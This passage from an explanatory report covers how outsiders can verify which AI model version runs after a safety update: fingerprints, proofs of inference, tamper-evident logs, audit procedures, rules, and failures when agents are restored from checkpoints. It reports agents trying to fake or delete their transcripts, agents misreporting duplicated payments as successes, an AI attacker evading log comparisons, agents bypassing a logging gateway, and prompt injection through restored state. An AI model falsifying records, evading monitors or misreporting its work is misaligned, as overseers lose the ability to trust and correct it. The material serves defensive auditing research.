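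Real ties are less even, and a match is less certain. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found that a prompt with a tie on one service was more likely to have one on another service running the same model (odds ratio 2.4). Between services running different models, there was almost no relationship (odds ratio 1.07). This suggests that ties are specific to a model, but that some disappear when the same model runs on another company's equipment. A reverted model on new hardware might therefore only partly match its old fingerprint.

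Slightly changing one parameter of version 41 defeats a hash check, but a fingerprint could still expose the disguised copy because its probabilities would be almost the same as version 41's. A developer could respond by training the old model for a few more steps, which would disturb the most sensitive fingerprints. Gao and colleagues' test also estimates how far apart two models are, so it might still show that the retrained model is closer to version 41 than to version 42.

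The observer has to collect the fingerprint while the old version is in service, because a provider can withdraw a closed model and leave nothing to measure. A regulator could collect it when approving a model, and could also keep the requests that the safety update was meant to block. If the chatbot again wrote fraudulent bank emails in response, that would matter more than a broken tie, though it would not show whether the cause was old weights, an old classifier or new training.

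### What the tests miss

Log probabilities vary even when nobody changes the model. Over two weeks, GPT-4.1's values for the prompt "x" fluctuated around their averages. A server processes many requests together, and the mix affects the arithmetic slightly, as do differences between chips. To avoid false alarms, Chauvin and colleagues flagged a change only when their measure was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They still could not tell whether the model or the equipment had changed.

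Routing can hide a partial reversion. If a provider sends 5 percent of requests, chosen at random, to version 41, there is a 46 percent chance that none of 15 test requests reaches it. If one does, the odd answer may look like noise. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 percent of requests to one model. A provider could also route requests by account or subject, and a tester might then never reach the old version.

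Tests of an API may also miss changes to a chatbot, which can have its own system prompt and filters. Testing xAI's API, for example, would not necessarily have revealed the old instructions that Grok received on X. Seven of the developers in *Silent Updates* ran both an API and a chatbot, and none disclosed which dated version its chatbot used. Likewise, the letter "x" is unlikely to trigger a safety classifier, so somebody could restore an old classifier without affecting the log-probability test.

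A provider could deceive testers by recognising their requests, which is easy when the prompt is a single letter, and sending only those to the current model. Chauvin and colleagues argue that this could create inconsistencies elsewhere, and that discovery would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Testers can disguise their prompts as ordinary questions, but longer tests cost more. A provider can also raise the cost without intending to deceive anyone. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token tests there.

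Contracts are another obstacle. Six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or competitive use, and Abraham and Bucknall think these terms could discourage independent testing.

Passing a test therefore proves little. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. It found that one service's GPT-5 answers differed from the official model's. The paper also notes that a pass would not prove that a service runs the model it claims to, because the test covers only the answers sampled.

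### Evidence that the provider has to supply

A cooperative provider can supply evidence with every answer. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. For every 32 tokens, the provider encodes the 128 largest activations from the last layer in 258 bytes. A verifier with the same weights runs the text through its own copy of the model and checks that the values match, allowing for rounding. Checking an answer is faster than generating it because the verifier can process all the tokens at once.

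In tests on models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, TOPLOC detected every substituted model and every altered system prompt, including a short instruction to praise tacos, and produced no false positives. But Ong and colleagues warn that slight fine-tuning and minor prompt edits are much harder to detect, and a safety update may consist of exactly these kinds of changes.

They also describe a way to cheat, in which a small model writes the answer and the large one reads it to produce a valid record. An old model could presumably write the answer while the current one supplied the record. *DiFR* (2025) offers a possible remedy. The verifier reruns the model with the same random seed and checks whether it would have chosen the same tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every misconfiguration tested.

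Both methods suit open models, or closed models whose developer trusts an auditor with the weights. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that a customer of a closed model has neither the weights nor the hidden system prompt.

A proof of inference lets an outsider check which model produced an answer without having the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, the provider can then prove mathematically that the committed model produces that answer from that prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the model.

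Such proofs have become much faster but still take far longer than running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds per proof for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a request of 4,096 tokens to a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, for 6.4 cents. Computing the same tokens without a proof is 41 to 50 times faster. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so the system suits open models.

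Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which hides the weights. According to Solberg, it works on a model with 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion, and produces proofs of 18.8 megabytes. By default, each proof checks only one token. Song says proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary deployment takes to read the same text.

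A provider could prove only a sample of its answers. If an auditor picked one answer in a thousand after customers had received them, the proofs would add about 5 percent to the provider's total computation, even if each proof took 50 times as much computation as the answer itself. The provider could not give the sampled answers special treatment, because it would not know in advance which ones the auditor would pick. This estimate is based on Sable's overhead, and no one has reported running such a scheme.

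A harder problem is that Sable and FlashProve produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, while commercial services use rounded decimals. Sable's version and the original rank the same token first in 86.3 percent of positions. Unless a provider serves the whole-number version to customers, it could therefore sometimes fail to prove an honest answer. Song's system instead checks random parts of the ordinary computation, and its commitment also covers hidden system prompts. Its main test used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and a proof took 450 seconds. At the default settings, almost half the computation can be wrong without the proof failing.

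Even a perfect proof shows only which committed model gave an answer. Like a signature, it does not show whether that model is current, so the customer still needs a record of the current commitment that the provider cannot change without detection.

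## Can a tamper-evident log prove which safety updates were made?

A regulator could ask the developer for a log of its safety updates to learn which model should be running. Suppose the log is a hash chain and a witness holds its latest head. The developer says that version 42 fixed a fraud problem in March and that the fix has been in place ever since. An auditor has to check three claims in that statement, and the hash chain helps with only one of them.

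| Claim | How it could be false | Would the chain reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the entries | Somebody deletes the entry for a failed safety test | Yes, if the witness's head covers that entry |
| The log has an entry for every change | The developer returns to version 41 and writes no entry | No |
| The servers run the version in the latest entry | The developer logs version 42 but leaves version 41 on a fifth of its servers | No |

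Auditors call the first property integrity and the second completeness.

### Why integrity cannot establish completeness

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that signing and chaining cannot close this gap. Applied to safety updates, the proof compares two possible histories. In one, the developer installs version 42 and keeps it. In the other, the developer also returns to version 41 for one night and doesn't log it. The log is identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict in both on the claim that version 42 stayed installed. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". A signature or an outside head does not change this, because both depend only on the entries that the developer chose to submit.

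The proof assumes that the audited party may leave out an action but never invents one. A party that also invented entries would be even harder to check.

Showing that a claim is false takes less evidence than showing that it is true. Zhao illustrates this with made-up records from a firm whose AI agent sends emails. The firm claims that a person approves every external email. The mail gateway, which another team runs, has a record of one outgoing email that has no approval in the complete approval log. That email contradicts the claim even if other records are missing. To support the claim, an auditor would need somebody other than the agent to supply a record of every email.

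In another part of the example, the agent's log is signed, chained and valid, and it lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have sent it from the same account. The auditor needs another record to tell which, but could not have learned of the fourth email from the log alone.

### Logs that were false from the start

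*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the program that writes a log falsifies it. The study looked at AI agents that write software, which run inside a harness, a program that passes messages between the model and its tools and records what happens. The researchers added a hash chain to the record of a harness called aider, then made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs.

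This was inevitable, because aider hashed whatever it wrote. The experiment also tested a remedy. A separate process, which the harness could not control, kept its own ledger of every message to and from the model, every program started and every file changed. A script then compared the two records, marking entries missing from aider's record as omissions and entries that appeared only there as fabrications. It found all 28 falsehoods.

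This was an easy test, since the researchers had planted the falsehoods and knew what to look for. In a harder one, they fixed the comparison rules before running three harnesses with another company's model, and then altered copies of the resulting records. The script found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier set, the script wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records when it used only the exceptions that the researchers had named beforehand. The number of false alarms fell to one after they added exceptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself.

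Harnesses also lose information unintentionally. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply in which the model requests several tool calls at once, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections for this reason or one other left gaps in 19 of its 28 runs in the harder test, though each record looked complete.

Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. The best of three AI models correctly identified 49 percent of altered records and wrongly flagged 5 percent of unaltered ones. A panel of people did worse, identifying 37 percent of altered records and wrongly flagging 10 percent of unaltered ones.

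The outside ledger has weaknesses too. When a harness sent the model a message falsely reporting that a failed software test had passed, the ledger recorded the false result along with the other messages. The error could still be detected from the ledger of programs, which contained the test's failure code. In another trial, an AI attacker that knew the comparison rules got past them 35 times by repeating a genuine sentence from the same record, a method that a one-line fix then blocked.

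Dai and colleagues assume that the ledger's operator is honest. To test whether the operator had tampered with it, they retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all matched. This check would provide little assurance for safety updates, because the AI developer is usually also the model provider. The experiments covered five harnesses and tasks lasting at most seven minutes, and none concerned the release of a model.

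Agents may also try to change the record. Brömme cites an independent investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The investigators documented attempts to fake, edit or delete parts of the transcripts. A log that agents can write to would therefore be weak evidence about those agents, even if it is chained.

### One entry for a safety update

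An update log is more useful if each entry contains details that somebody else can check. Version 42 stopped a chatbot from helping with fraudulent bank emails. Its entry might look like this, with invented figures:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Position | Entry 318, with the hash of entry 317 |
| Old state | Hash of version 41's manifest |
| New state | Hash of version 42's manifest |
| Reason | Version 41 helped to write fraudulent bank emails |
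| Approvers | Signatures of two release managers |
| Evaluation result | Helped with 4 of 500 fraud requests (version 41: 310); refused 6 of 500 ordinary banking requests (version 41: 5) |
| Evidence | Hashes of the test questions and transcripts |
| Time | Approved March 3, 14:00 UTC; installation due by March 5, 14:00 UTC |
| Deployment scope | All 1,000 servers |

The two state hashes link each entry to the next. The next entry for these servers should start from version 42, so if it starts from version 41, a change is missing from the log. But a developer who went back to version 41 for a night and then returned to version 42 could leave out both changes, and the remaining entries would still link correctly.

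The manifest hash covers the weights, the classifier and the system prompt, so the log can record a change to any of them. Documentation rules may not require covering all three. Zhao notes that draft templates NIST published in July 2026 cover only data sets and models, and leave whole systems to future work.

The approvers should sign the new manifest hash and the deployment scope. If they signed only the word "approved", somebody could attach their signatures to a different release. They should also use public-key signatures, because then only the approver needs to hold the signing key. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks an agent's actions against a policy and verifies users' messages with secret keys that the gateway also holds. The gateway could therefore produce a valid message itself, so its record would not convince an outsider who distrusted it.

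Two signatures also do not guarantee that two people signed. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that packages and signs records of agent runs. The system requires different keys for proposing and approving a release, but the paper notes that one person can hold both.

The chain shows that the developer recorded a result of 4 out of 500, but not whether that result is true. To find out, an auditor can check the transcripts against their hashes and recount, or rerun the test on version 42. The entry includes the figure for ordinary requests because a model that refused everything would score a perfect zero on the fraud requests. For this reason, Zhao recommends comparing any evaluation with a trivial rule. In one benchmark for finding agents with more access than they need, a set of detection rules scored 0.65 out of 1, while a rule that flagged every agent scored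 0.60.

### Comparing the entry with other records

To check completeness, the auditor needs a record that the developer does not write. The key service proposed earlier for enforcing version rules could supply one, if an outside company ran it and logged which server received which key. Suppose the developer never raised the minimum version, so the service still gives out keys for version 41. The auditor then finds the following:

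| Date | Developer's update log | Key service's log | Attestation from 20 random servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 5 | Version 42 on all 1,000 servers | Version 42 keys sent to 1,000 servers | 20 run version 42 |
| March 12 | No new entry | Version 41 keys sent to 200 servers | 16 run version 42, 4 run version 41 |

The check has four steps:

1. Verify the developer's chain against the head that the witness holds.
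2. For each entry in the update log, look for the matching keys. If only 600 servers had received a key for version 42, the developer would have overstated the update.
3. For each key that the service sent, look for an entry that allows it. The 200 keys for version 41 have none.
4. Choose servers at random and send each a new random number. Check that the signed attestation contains this number and the hash of the expected manifest.

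An auditor who worked only from the developer's entries would do step 2 and miss the reversion. Step 4 is needed because the key service's log shows that a server was able to load version 41, but not whether the server is running it.

In this example, the four attested servers are enough to contradict the developer's claim. If the key service had lost its log for March 12 and nobody had collected attestations, the verdict for that day would be undecidable. Zhao advises auditors to report a lost record as a separate finding, not as proof of a violation.

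The number of servers to sample depends on the smallest reversion worth detecting. If 200 of the 1,000 servers run version 41, a random sample of 20 misses all of them about 1 percent of the time. If only ten do, the sample misses them about 82 percent of the time. The key service's log doesn't have this weakness because it covers every request.

But it covers only servers that need a key. A developer with an unencrypted copy of version 41 could run it on ordinary machines that never contact the key service and aren't on the list of servers given to the auditor. Customers' devices could refuse to send requests to machines without attestation, as Apple's do, or outsiders could compare the chatbot's answers with a stored fingerprint of version 41. Without such a measure, the auditor can catch some reversions but can't rule out others.

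The second record also has to come from someone independent of the suspect. Zhao treats another team in the same company as independent, which is reasonable when the suspect is an agent or the team that runs it. If the suspect is the whole company, the record has to come from outside the company. This procedure combines Zhao's method with the key service, and neither has been tested for this purpose. Zhao did not run a trial of the method, and the key service is only a proposal.

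### Three logging systems for AI agents

Several recent systems that log what agents do could also log safety updates, since both kinds of log need a trustworthy writer and a copy of the log's head kept outside the system. The third system in the table is the Agent Flight Recorder from Bindschaedler and colleagues.

| System | Who writes the log | Who holds the head | What its designers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
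| aiAuthZ | A gateway on a separate machine | The operator, who may also store it elsewhere | Mainly whether the gateway blocks forbidden actions |
| NovaFabric | Software that observes the agent, and a collector that signs the records | A log operator, with witnesses that co-sign | Three kinds of tampering, and how much of the expected evidence was present |
| Agent Flight Recorder | A recorder that intercepts the agent's tool calls | A public blockchain | Edits, deletions, reordering and forks |

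Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the Agent Flight Recorder by tampering with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions. A hash chain alone detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed the tenth each time because that was the last event. Grouping the events into Merkle trees also caught changes to the last event, but only the blockchain anchor revealed a forked log. All the tampering happened after the events were recorded, and the designers state that completeness is not one of their goals.

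While testing aiAuthZ with two agent programs, Kodathala accidentally found a way around its log. The agents' built-in tools were still switched on alongside the gateway, and the model used them for the sensitive action. It never contacted the gateway, so the gateway had nothing to log. Kodathala's strongest remedy is to keep passwords and other secrets only on the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses it has no secrets to use. Withholding the keys to a model's weights works the same way.

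An early version of NovaFabric recorded no network calls, file changes or human approvals, and reported no error. This failure matters more for safety updates, because a log of releases with the same fault could be validly signed and still contain no approvals. Seyedkazemi Ardebili noticed the loss only after listing the kinds of evidence that each test run should have produced and comparing the list with the record. After the repair, the records contained on average 65 percent of the expected kinds of evidence, and most of the missing kinds were ones that NovaFabric cannot yet capture.

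NovaFabric's verification rejected records with a changed field, a missing seal or an altered timestamp. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that it cannot detect a false record signed with the proper key.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway inside a TEE. Attestation would then make it harder for an operator to secretly switch off logging. They leave this to future work.

### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

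A log of safety updates may contain personal data, such as an approver's name or the customer messages that revealed the problem. Privacy law may require the developer to erase some of it, but deleting an entry would break the chain. The usual solution is to keep the data outside the chain and include only its hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ detailsᵢ ‖ H(dataᵢ))

Here detailsᵢ contains the permanent fields, such as the time and the manifest hashes, and dataᵢ contains the personal data, which the developer stores separately in encrypted form. Erasing dataᵢ leaves its hash in place, so an auditor can still compute hᵢ and every later hash.

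In aiAuthZ, the gateway clears the encrypted data once its retention period ends, marks the entry as redacted, and adds a new entry recording the redaction. Without the new entry, a developer could use privacy as an excuse to remove embarrassing test transcripts without anyone noticing.

Destroying the encryption key has the same effect as destroying the data, provided nobody can recreate the key. The Agent Flight Recorder computes a separate key for each event from a batch key, which it computes from a master secret, so an operator can give an auditor the keys to three events without revealing the rest. But deleting an event's key erases nothing, because the operator can recompute it. Bindschaedler and colleagues say the operator has to destroy or replace the batch's key material. By the same reasoning, the operator would also have to destroy the master secret, since it can be used to recompute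 the batch key. The operator would first have to re-encrypt, under new keys, everything it wanted to keep.

Old copies create a similar problem. If the developer's backups include last month's keys and encrypted data, anyone who restores them undoes the erasure. This is a rollback attack on the deletion, and the chain would not reveal it because restoring the backups does not change the chain.

The remaining hash can also reveal the data. If dataᵢ is just the name of one of 300 employees, anyone can hash all 300 names and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by hashing a long random value together with the name and erasing both.

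Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that any of this satisfies the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. They note that compliance depends partly on whether someone could still link the remaining details to a person.

Erasure also removes evidence, because nobody can recount the 4 out of 500 once the developer erases the transcripts behind that figure. It therefore makes sense to test with invented messages where possible, and to identify approvers in the permanent part by a number whose link to a name can be erased.

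### What the rules require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically for as long as they exist. According to Zhao, who cites a July 2026 amendment, this requirement applies from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to the products covered by Annex I. Whether a chatbot counts as high-risk depends on its use.

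Article 12 does not prescribe cryptographic tamper evidence, according to Bindschaedler and colleagues. Zhao adds that it does not specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. An ordinary log that the developer can edit might therefore satisfy it. A tamper-evident log could still help a developer with other duties under the Act. Brömme points out that providers of high-risk systems generally have to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and an anchored log could support the developer's account of when it learned of the incident.

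Technical standards may go further than the law. A September 2026 IETF draft on authorising AI agents requires tamper-evident audit records, though it is unfinished and not legally binding. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, had reached its final draft by then.

In the United States, the main promise of outside audits is voluntary. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report that President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, with the signatures of six AI companies. In December, the companies agreed on dates for carrying it out, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

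| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

None of these commitments mentions logs or tamper evidence, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The internal standards due in January could require an update log with an outside witness. They could also require someone other than the developer to keep a deployment record, which the new auditors could compare with the log.

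## What goes wrong when an AI agent is restored to an earlier state?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a command line or a payment service, through the harness around it. Its state changes with every step, while the model's weights stay the same between releases. Many systems save agent checkpoints so that, if the agent fails two hours into a task, the user or the software can return to one instead of starting again. This rollback is an intended feature, but it can still let an agent pay a bill twice or reuse a permission it has already used up.

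Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems that save agent checkpoints and sorted them by what they restore. They tested five:

| Type of checkpoint | Systems tested | What it restores | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework state | LangGraph, CrewAI | Conversation, results so far, pending steps | The files the agent is working on, running programs |
| Workspace | Hermes, Cline | Project files, and sometimes part of the conversation | Running programs, files outside the project |
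| Virtual machine | E2B | All files and memory in the agent's isolated machine | Everything outside that machine |

Hermes restores the files but undoes only the latest turn of the conversation. Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both.

A rollback can also leave behind traces of the steps it was meant to undo. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a complete rollback has to remove those steps from the session history, the agent's long-term memory and the server that runs the model. Otherwise they can affect the agent's later work.

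### The outside world does not go back

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices, and a manager has to approve each payment:

1. The manager approves one payment of $500. The system saves a checkpoint in which the approval is unused and the payment is pending.
2. The agent sends the payment, and the bank carries it out.
3. The agent crashes before the system saves a record of the payment.
4. The system restores the checkpoint. The approval is unused again, so the agent pays another $500.

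The manager approved $500, but the company has paid $1,000. Wu and colleagues produced this outcome in LangGraph, where one approval led to two payments.

Harm can also arise entirely inside the agent's own system. Suppose an agent removes malware from a software project, scans the cleaned files and notes that they passed. Something then goes wrong, and the user restores the files from before the cleaning. This replaces the cleaned files and brings back the malware, but the conversation still contains the genuine scan result for the cleaned files, so the agent releases the project as safe. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this with Hermes.

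They call the missing property execution continuity, which requires that the state, decisions and effects an agent carries through a restore all fit together in one valid history. As in Memoir's definition of state continuity, a restore can violate it in two ways. It can create a state that could never have arisen without the restore, such as the infected project with a passed scan. It can also return the agent to a state that was once valid and let it take a step that is no longer valid, such as making the payment again.

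A monotonic counter would prevent neither, because a user who restores an agent knows that a newer state exists and wants the older one. A counter that refused every old checkpoint would disable the feature. The system could instead record the restore as a new, approved step, as REBOUND does for an authorised rollback of a release. The counter and the log would then be consistent, but the agent would still pay twice, because the harm comes from combining authentic parts from different moments.

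### Five ways a correct restore can fail

Wu and colleagues identify five failures, none of which requires anyone to tamper with a checkpoint:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing parts: the checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs | An agent checks a settings file and notes that it is valid. After a crash the note returns, but the system rebuilds the file from an unchecked template |
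| Mismatched parts: the checkpoint combines parts from different moments | The agent's notes show that a repaired program passed its tests, but the restored program is the unrepaired one |
| Changed surroundings: the outside world has moved on | A restored mailing list still includes an employee who has since left |
| Different replay: the repeated steps turn out differently | A random selection of tests finds a defect, but after a restore another selection misses it |
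| Forgotten effects: the agent loses its record of something it did | An agent creates a cloud password, forgets it and creates another, so the first stays active with nobody managing it |

To measure how often these failures occur, the researchers ran 347 tasks from two public benchmarks, including programming, system administration and database work, on each of the five systems, for a total of 1,735 runs. In each run, they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own restore function, repeated the later steps where necessary and used a group of AI agents to find failures. When they checked the results by hand, 98.7 percent of the reported failures were real, and the agents had found 99.9 percent of those present.

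| Failure | Framework state, percent of 694 runs | Workspace, percent of 694 runs | Virtual machine, percent of 347 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing parts | 90 | 78 | 0 |
| Mismatched parts | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Changed surroundings | 14 | 6 | 16 |
| Different replay | 73 | 71 | 50 |
| Forgotten effects | 3 | 2 | 0.3 |

A virtual machine snapshot captures files and memory at the same instant, which explains its two zeros at the top. However, E2B restores a snapshot by creating a new machine, and it can create several from the same snapshot. If the snapshot contained an unused approval, every machine created from it would have that approval. This would be the cloning problem again, though Wu and colleagues do not report such an attack.

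The figures don't rank the systems, because each system saves checkpoints at different moments. They also don't measure how often an attacker could benefit, because the study counted any change that could alter the task's outcome as relevant to security, including many harmless differences. Still, when the researchers picked 30 of the failures and tried to exploit them by giving the agent malicious instructions, all 30 attempts succeeded.

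Forgotten effects were rare mainly because few of the tasks did anything outside the agent's own machine. Wu and colleagues therefore built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed online resources, and interrupted each one between taking the action and saving a record of it. Recovery failed in 90 cases when the agent acted first, typically because it repeated the action, and in 93 when it saved the record first, because the restored agent skipped an action it had never taken. An enclave faces a similar dilemma over whether to save its file or raise its counter first.

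A restored agent can find it hard to notice that its surroundings have changed, because its notes may look the same but mean something else. In a demonstration with Cline, a user had approved mail forwarding for a test mailbox. After a restore, the mail service applied the forwarding rule to the real mailbox, which had become the active one in the meantime. The researchers also found 1,357 expressions in the agents' saved state whose meaning depended on outside conditions, including 222 uses of "now". They recommend saving exact times, names and versions instead.

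### Why the bank treats a retry as a new payment

Many payment services prevent duplicate payments with an idempotency key, a unique reference that the client attaches to a request. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the earlier result instead of paying again. This works when the retry is identical to the original request. Similarly, Memoir could safely repeat a step after a crash because it gave the same inputs to a deterministic program.

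A restored language model can send a different request when it retries a payment, as Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *ACRFence*. If the agent created its key after the checkpoint, the restore erases the key and the agent creates another. It may also word the request differently. Even with the randomness setting at zero, small rounding differences in the processors can cause a model to produce different text. The bank receives an unfamiliar key and treats the retry as a new payment.

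In one test, an agent made transfers through a simulated bank that checked for duplicate keys. All ten restores led to a second payment, while none of ten runs without a restore did. The test used only one model, but any agent that loses its key in a restore and has to invent a new one would have the same problem.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a restored agent could reuse an approval. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent deletes it. An employee then restores the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data. When the simulated approval service checked only the approval's signature, the reused approval worked in both trials. When the service kept a record of used approvals, it rejected the reused one. That record also needs protection against rollback. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about Vault,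 a program for storing passwords and keys, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored an old snapshot of Vault's database.

Their proposed defence, ACRFence, sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible action. After a restore, another language model compares each new request with the log, ignoring details such as reference numbers that change from one attempt to the next:

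| What the restored agent requests | What ACRFence does |
|---|---|
| The same payment in different words | Returns the bank's earlier answer without paying again |
| A payment to somebody else | Blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task |
| An action with a used approval | Warns the agent before it sends the request |

Zheng and colleagues had not yet built ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the model that does the comparing could make mistakes or be deceived. The log would have to stay outside the checkpoint, or restoring the checkpoint would erase it too. A crash after the bank has paid but before ACRFence has logged the answer would presumably leave the same gap Wu and colleagues found.

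A simpler remedy is to retry with the original key. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran 25,930 tests in which agents used simulated services that sometimes failed or answered late. These agents kept their memory, so they had an easier task than a restored agent would. When every service accepted keys, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28 to 4 percent. In tests where the original request was still on its way, none of the 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate, while the only two retries with a new key both did.

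Asking the bank whether the payment went through is less reliable, because a delayed payment may arrive after the agent has checked. In that situation, even the strongest models duplicated the action in 56 percent of runs. Agents reported success in 90 percent of the runs where they had duplicated an action, so their reports would not alert the owner. Li suggests that the harness assign one key to each intended action and replace any new key the model supplies. For the key to survive a restore, the harness would have to save it before the agent acts, in or outside the checkpoint.

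Other designs try to restore the parts together. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns the agent's context and its environment to the same checkpoint and keeps a memory of earlier attempts. Li notes that it answers repeated outside calls from its log. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) sets out machine-checked rules for resuming, tests five frameworks against them and provides a fix for the software that saves checkpoints. Only 27 of the 435 works covered by the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) offer any rollback mechanism.

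A restored agent may repeat its mistake if it has no memory of earlier attempts. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs by groups of agents. Restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again.

### When somebody else restores the agent's memory

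The host can also mount ordinary rollback attacks on agents. *ElephantAgent* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company whose agent sends code to an outside reviewer. The company later updates the agent's instructions so that confidential code goes only to an internal reviewer. If the host restores the old instructions, the agent sends confidential code outside the company.

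ElephantAgent protects the parts of an agent's context that guide its decisions:

- the names, descriptions, input formats and permissions of its tools
- its long-term instructions
- the transcript of its work
- selected files that it manages, such as its notes

A component called the Context Guard runs with the agent inside a TEE, where the host cannot switch it off. For each user query, it follows these steps:

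1. It hashes the protected context into one digest.
2. It asks a ledger based on Nimble for the latest approved digest.
3. It stops if the two digests differ.
4. At every request to the model, it checks that the request contains the approved context, since something could have changed after step 3.
5. When the query is finished, it records the new digest in the ledger before it accepts the changes locally.

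Jin and colleagues added the ElephantAgent defence to DeepSeek Harness, a program for running agents, and restored old instructions in ten trials. The unprotected agent leaked a confidential code every time, and the protected one never did. Five other defences leaked it in seven to ten trials each. One signs every memory entry, but the old entries still had valid signatures. Another stores a hash of each approved tool description, but the attacker restored those hashes along with the old instructions.

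In ten further trials, a provider changed a tool's description after the tool had been approved. The unprotected agent leaked data in five trials and ElephantAgent in none. Another 140 attacks on ElephantAgent itself also failed. ElephantAgent increased running time on coding tasks by 2 to 7 percent, after correction for variations in the model's speed. The ledger's five nodes ran on only two virtual machines, both rented from one cloud company, so the tests provide little evidence about an operator who controls all five nodes.

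ElephantAgent does not cover ordinary workspace files, because programs rewrite them too often. In ten trials, the host put malicious instructions in such a file, and they entered the agent's transcript as a normal tool result. The infected project with a passed scan would presumably go undetected too, since only the files would have changed. Jin and colleagues also note that a crash between a payment and its ledger entry can still cause a duplicate payment, and they recommend idempotency keys to prevent this.

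If malicious instructions get into the transcript, the user can deliberately return to an earlier state. An auditor (another AI model in the tests) reads the recorded history and identifies the step where the instructions entered. ElephantAgent then restores the last state saved before that step, starts a new ledger from it, and closes the old one so that nobody can resume the compromised state. This worked in all ten trials. The user has to reapply any legitimate changes made after the restored state was saved, and the restore does not reverse payments or messages the agent has already sent.
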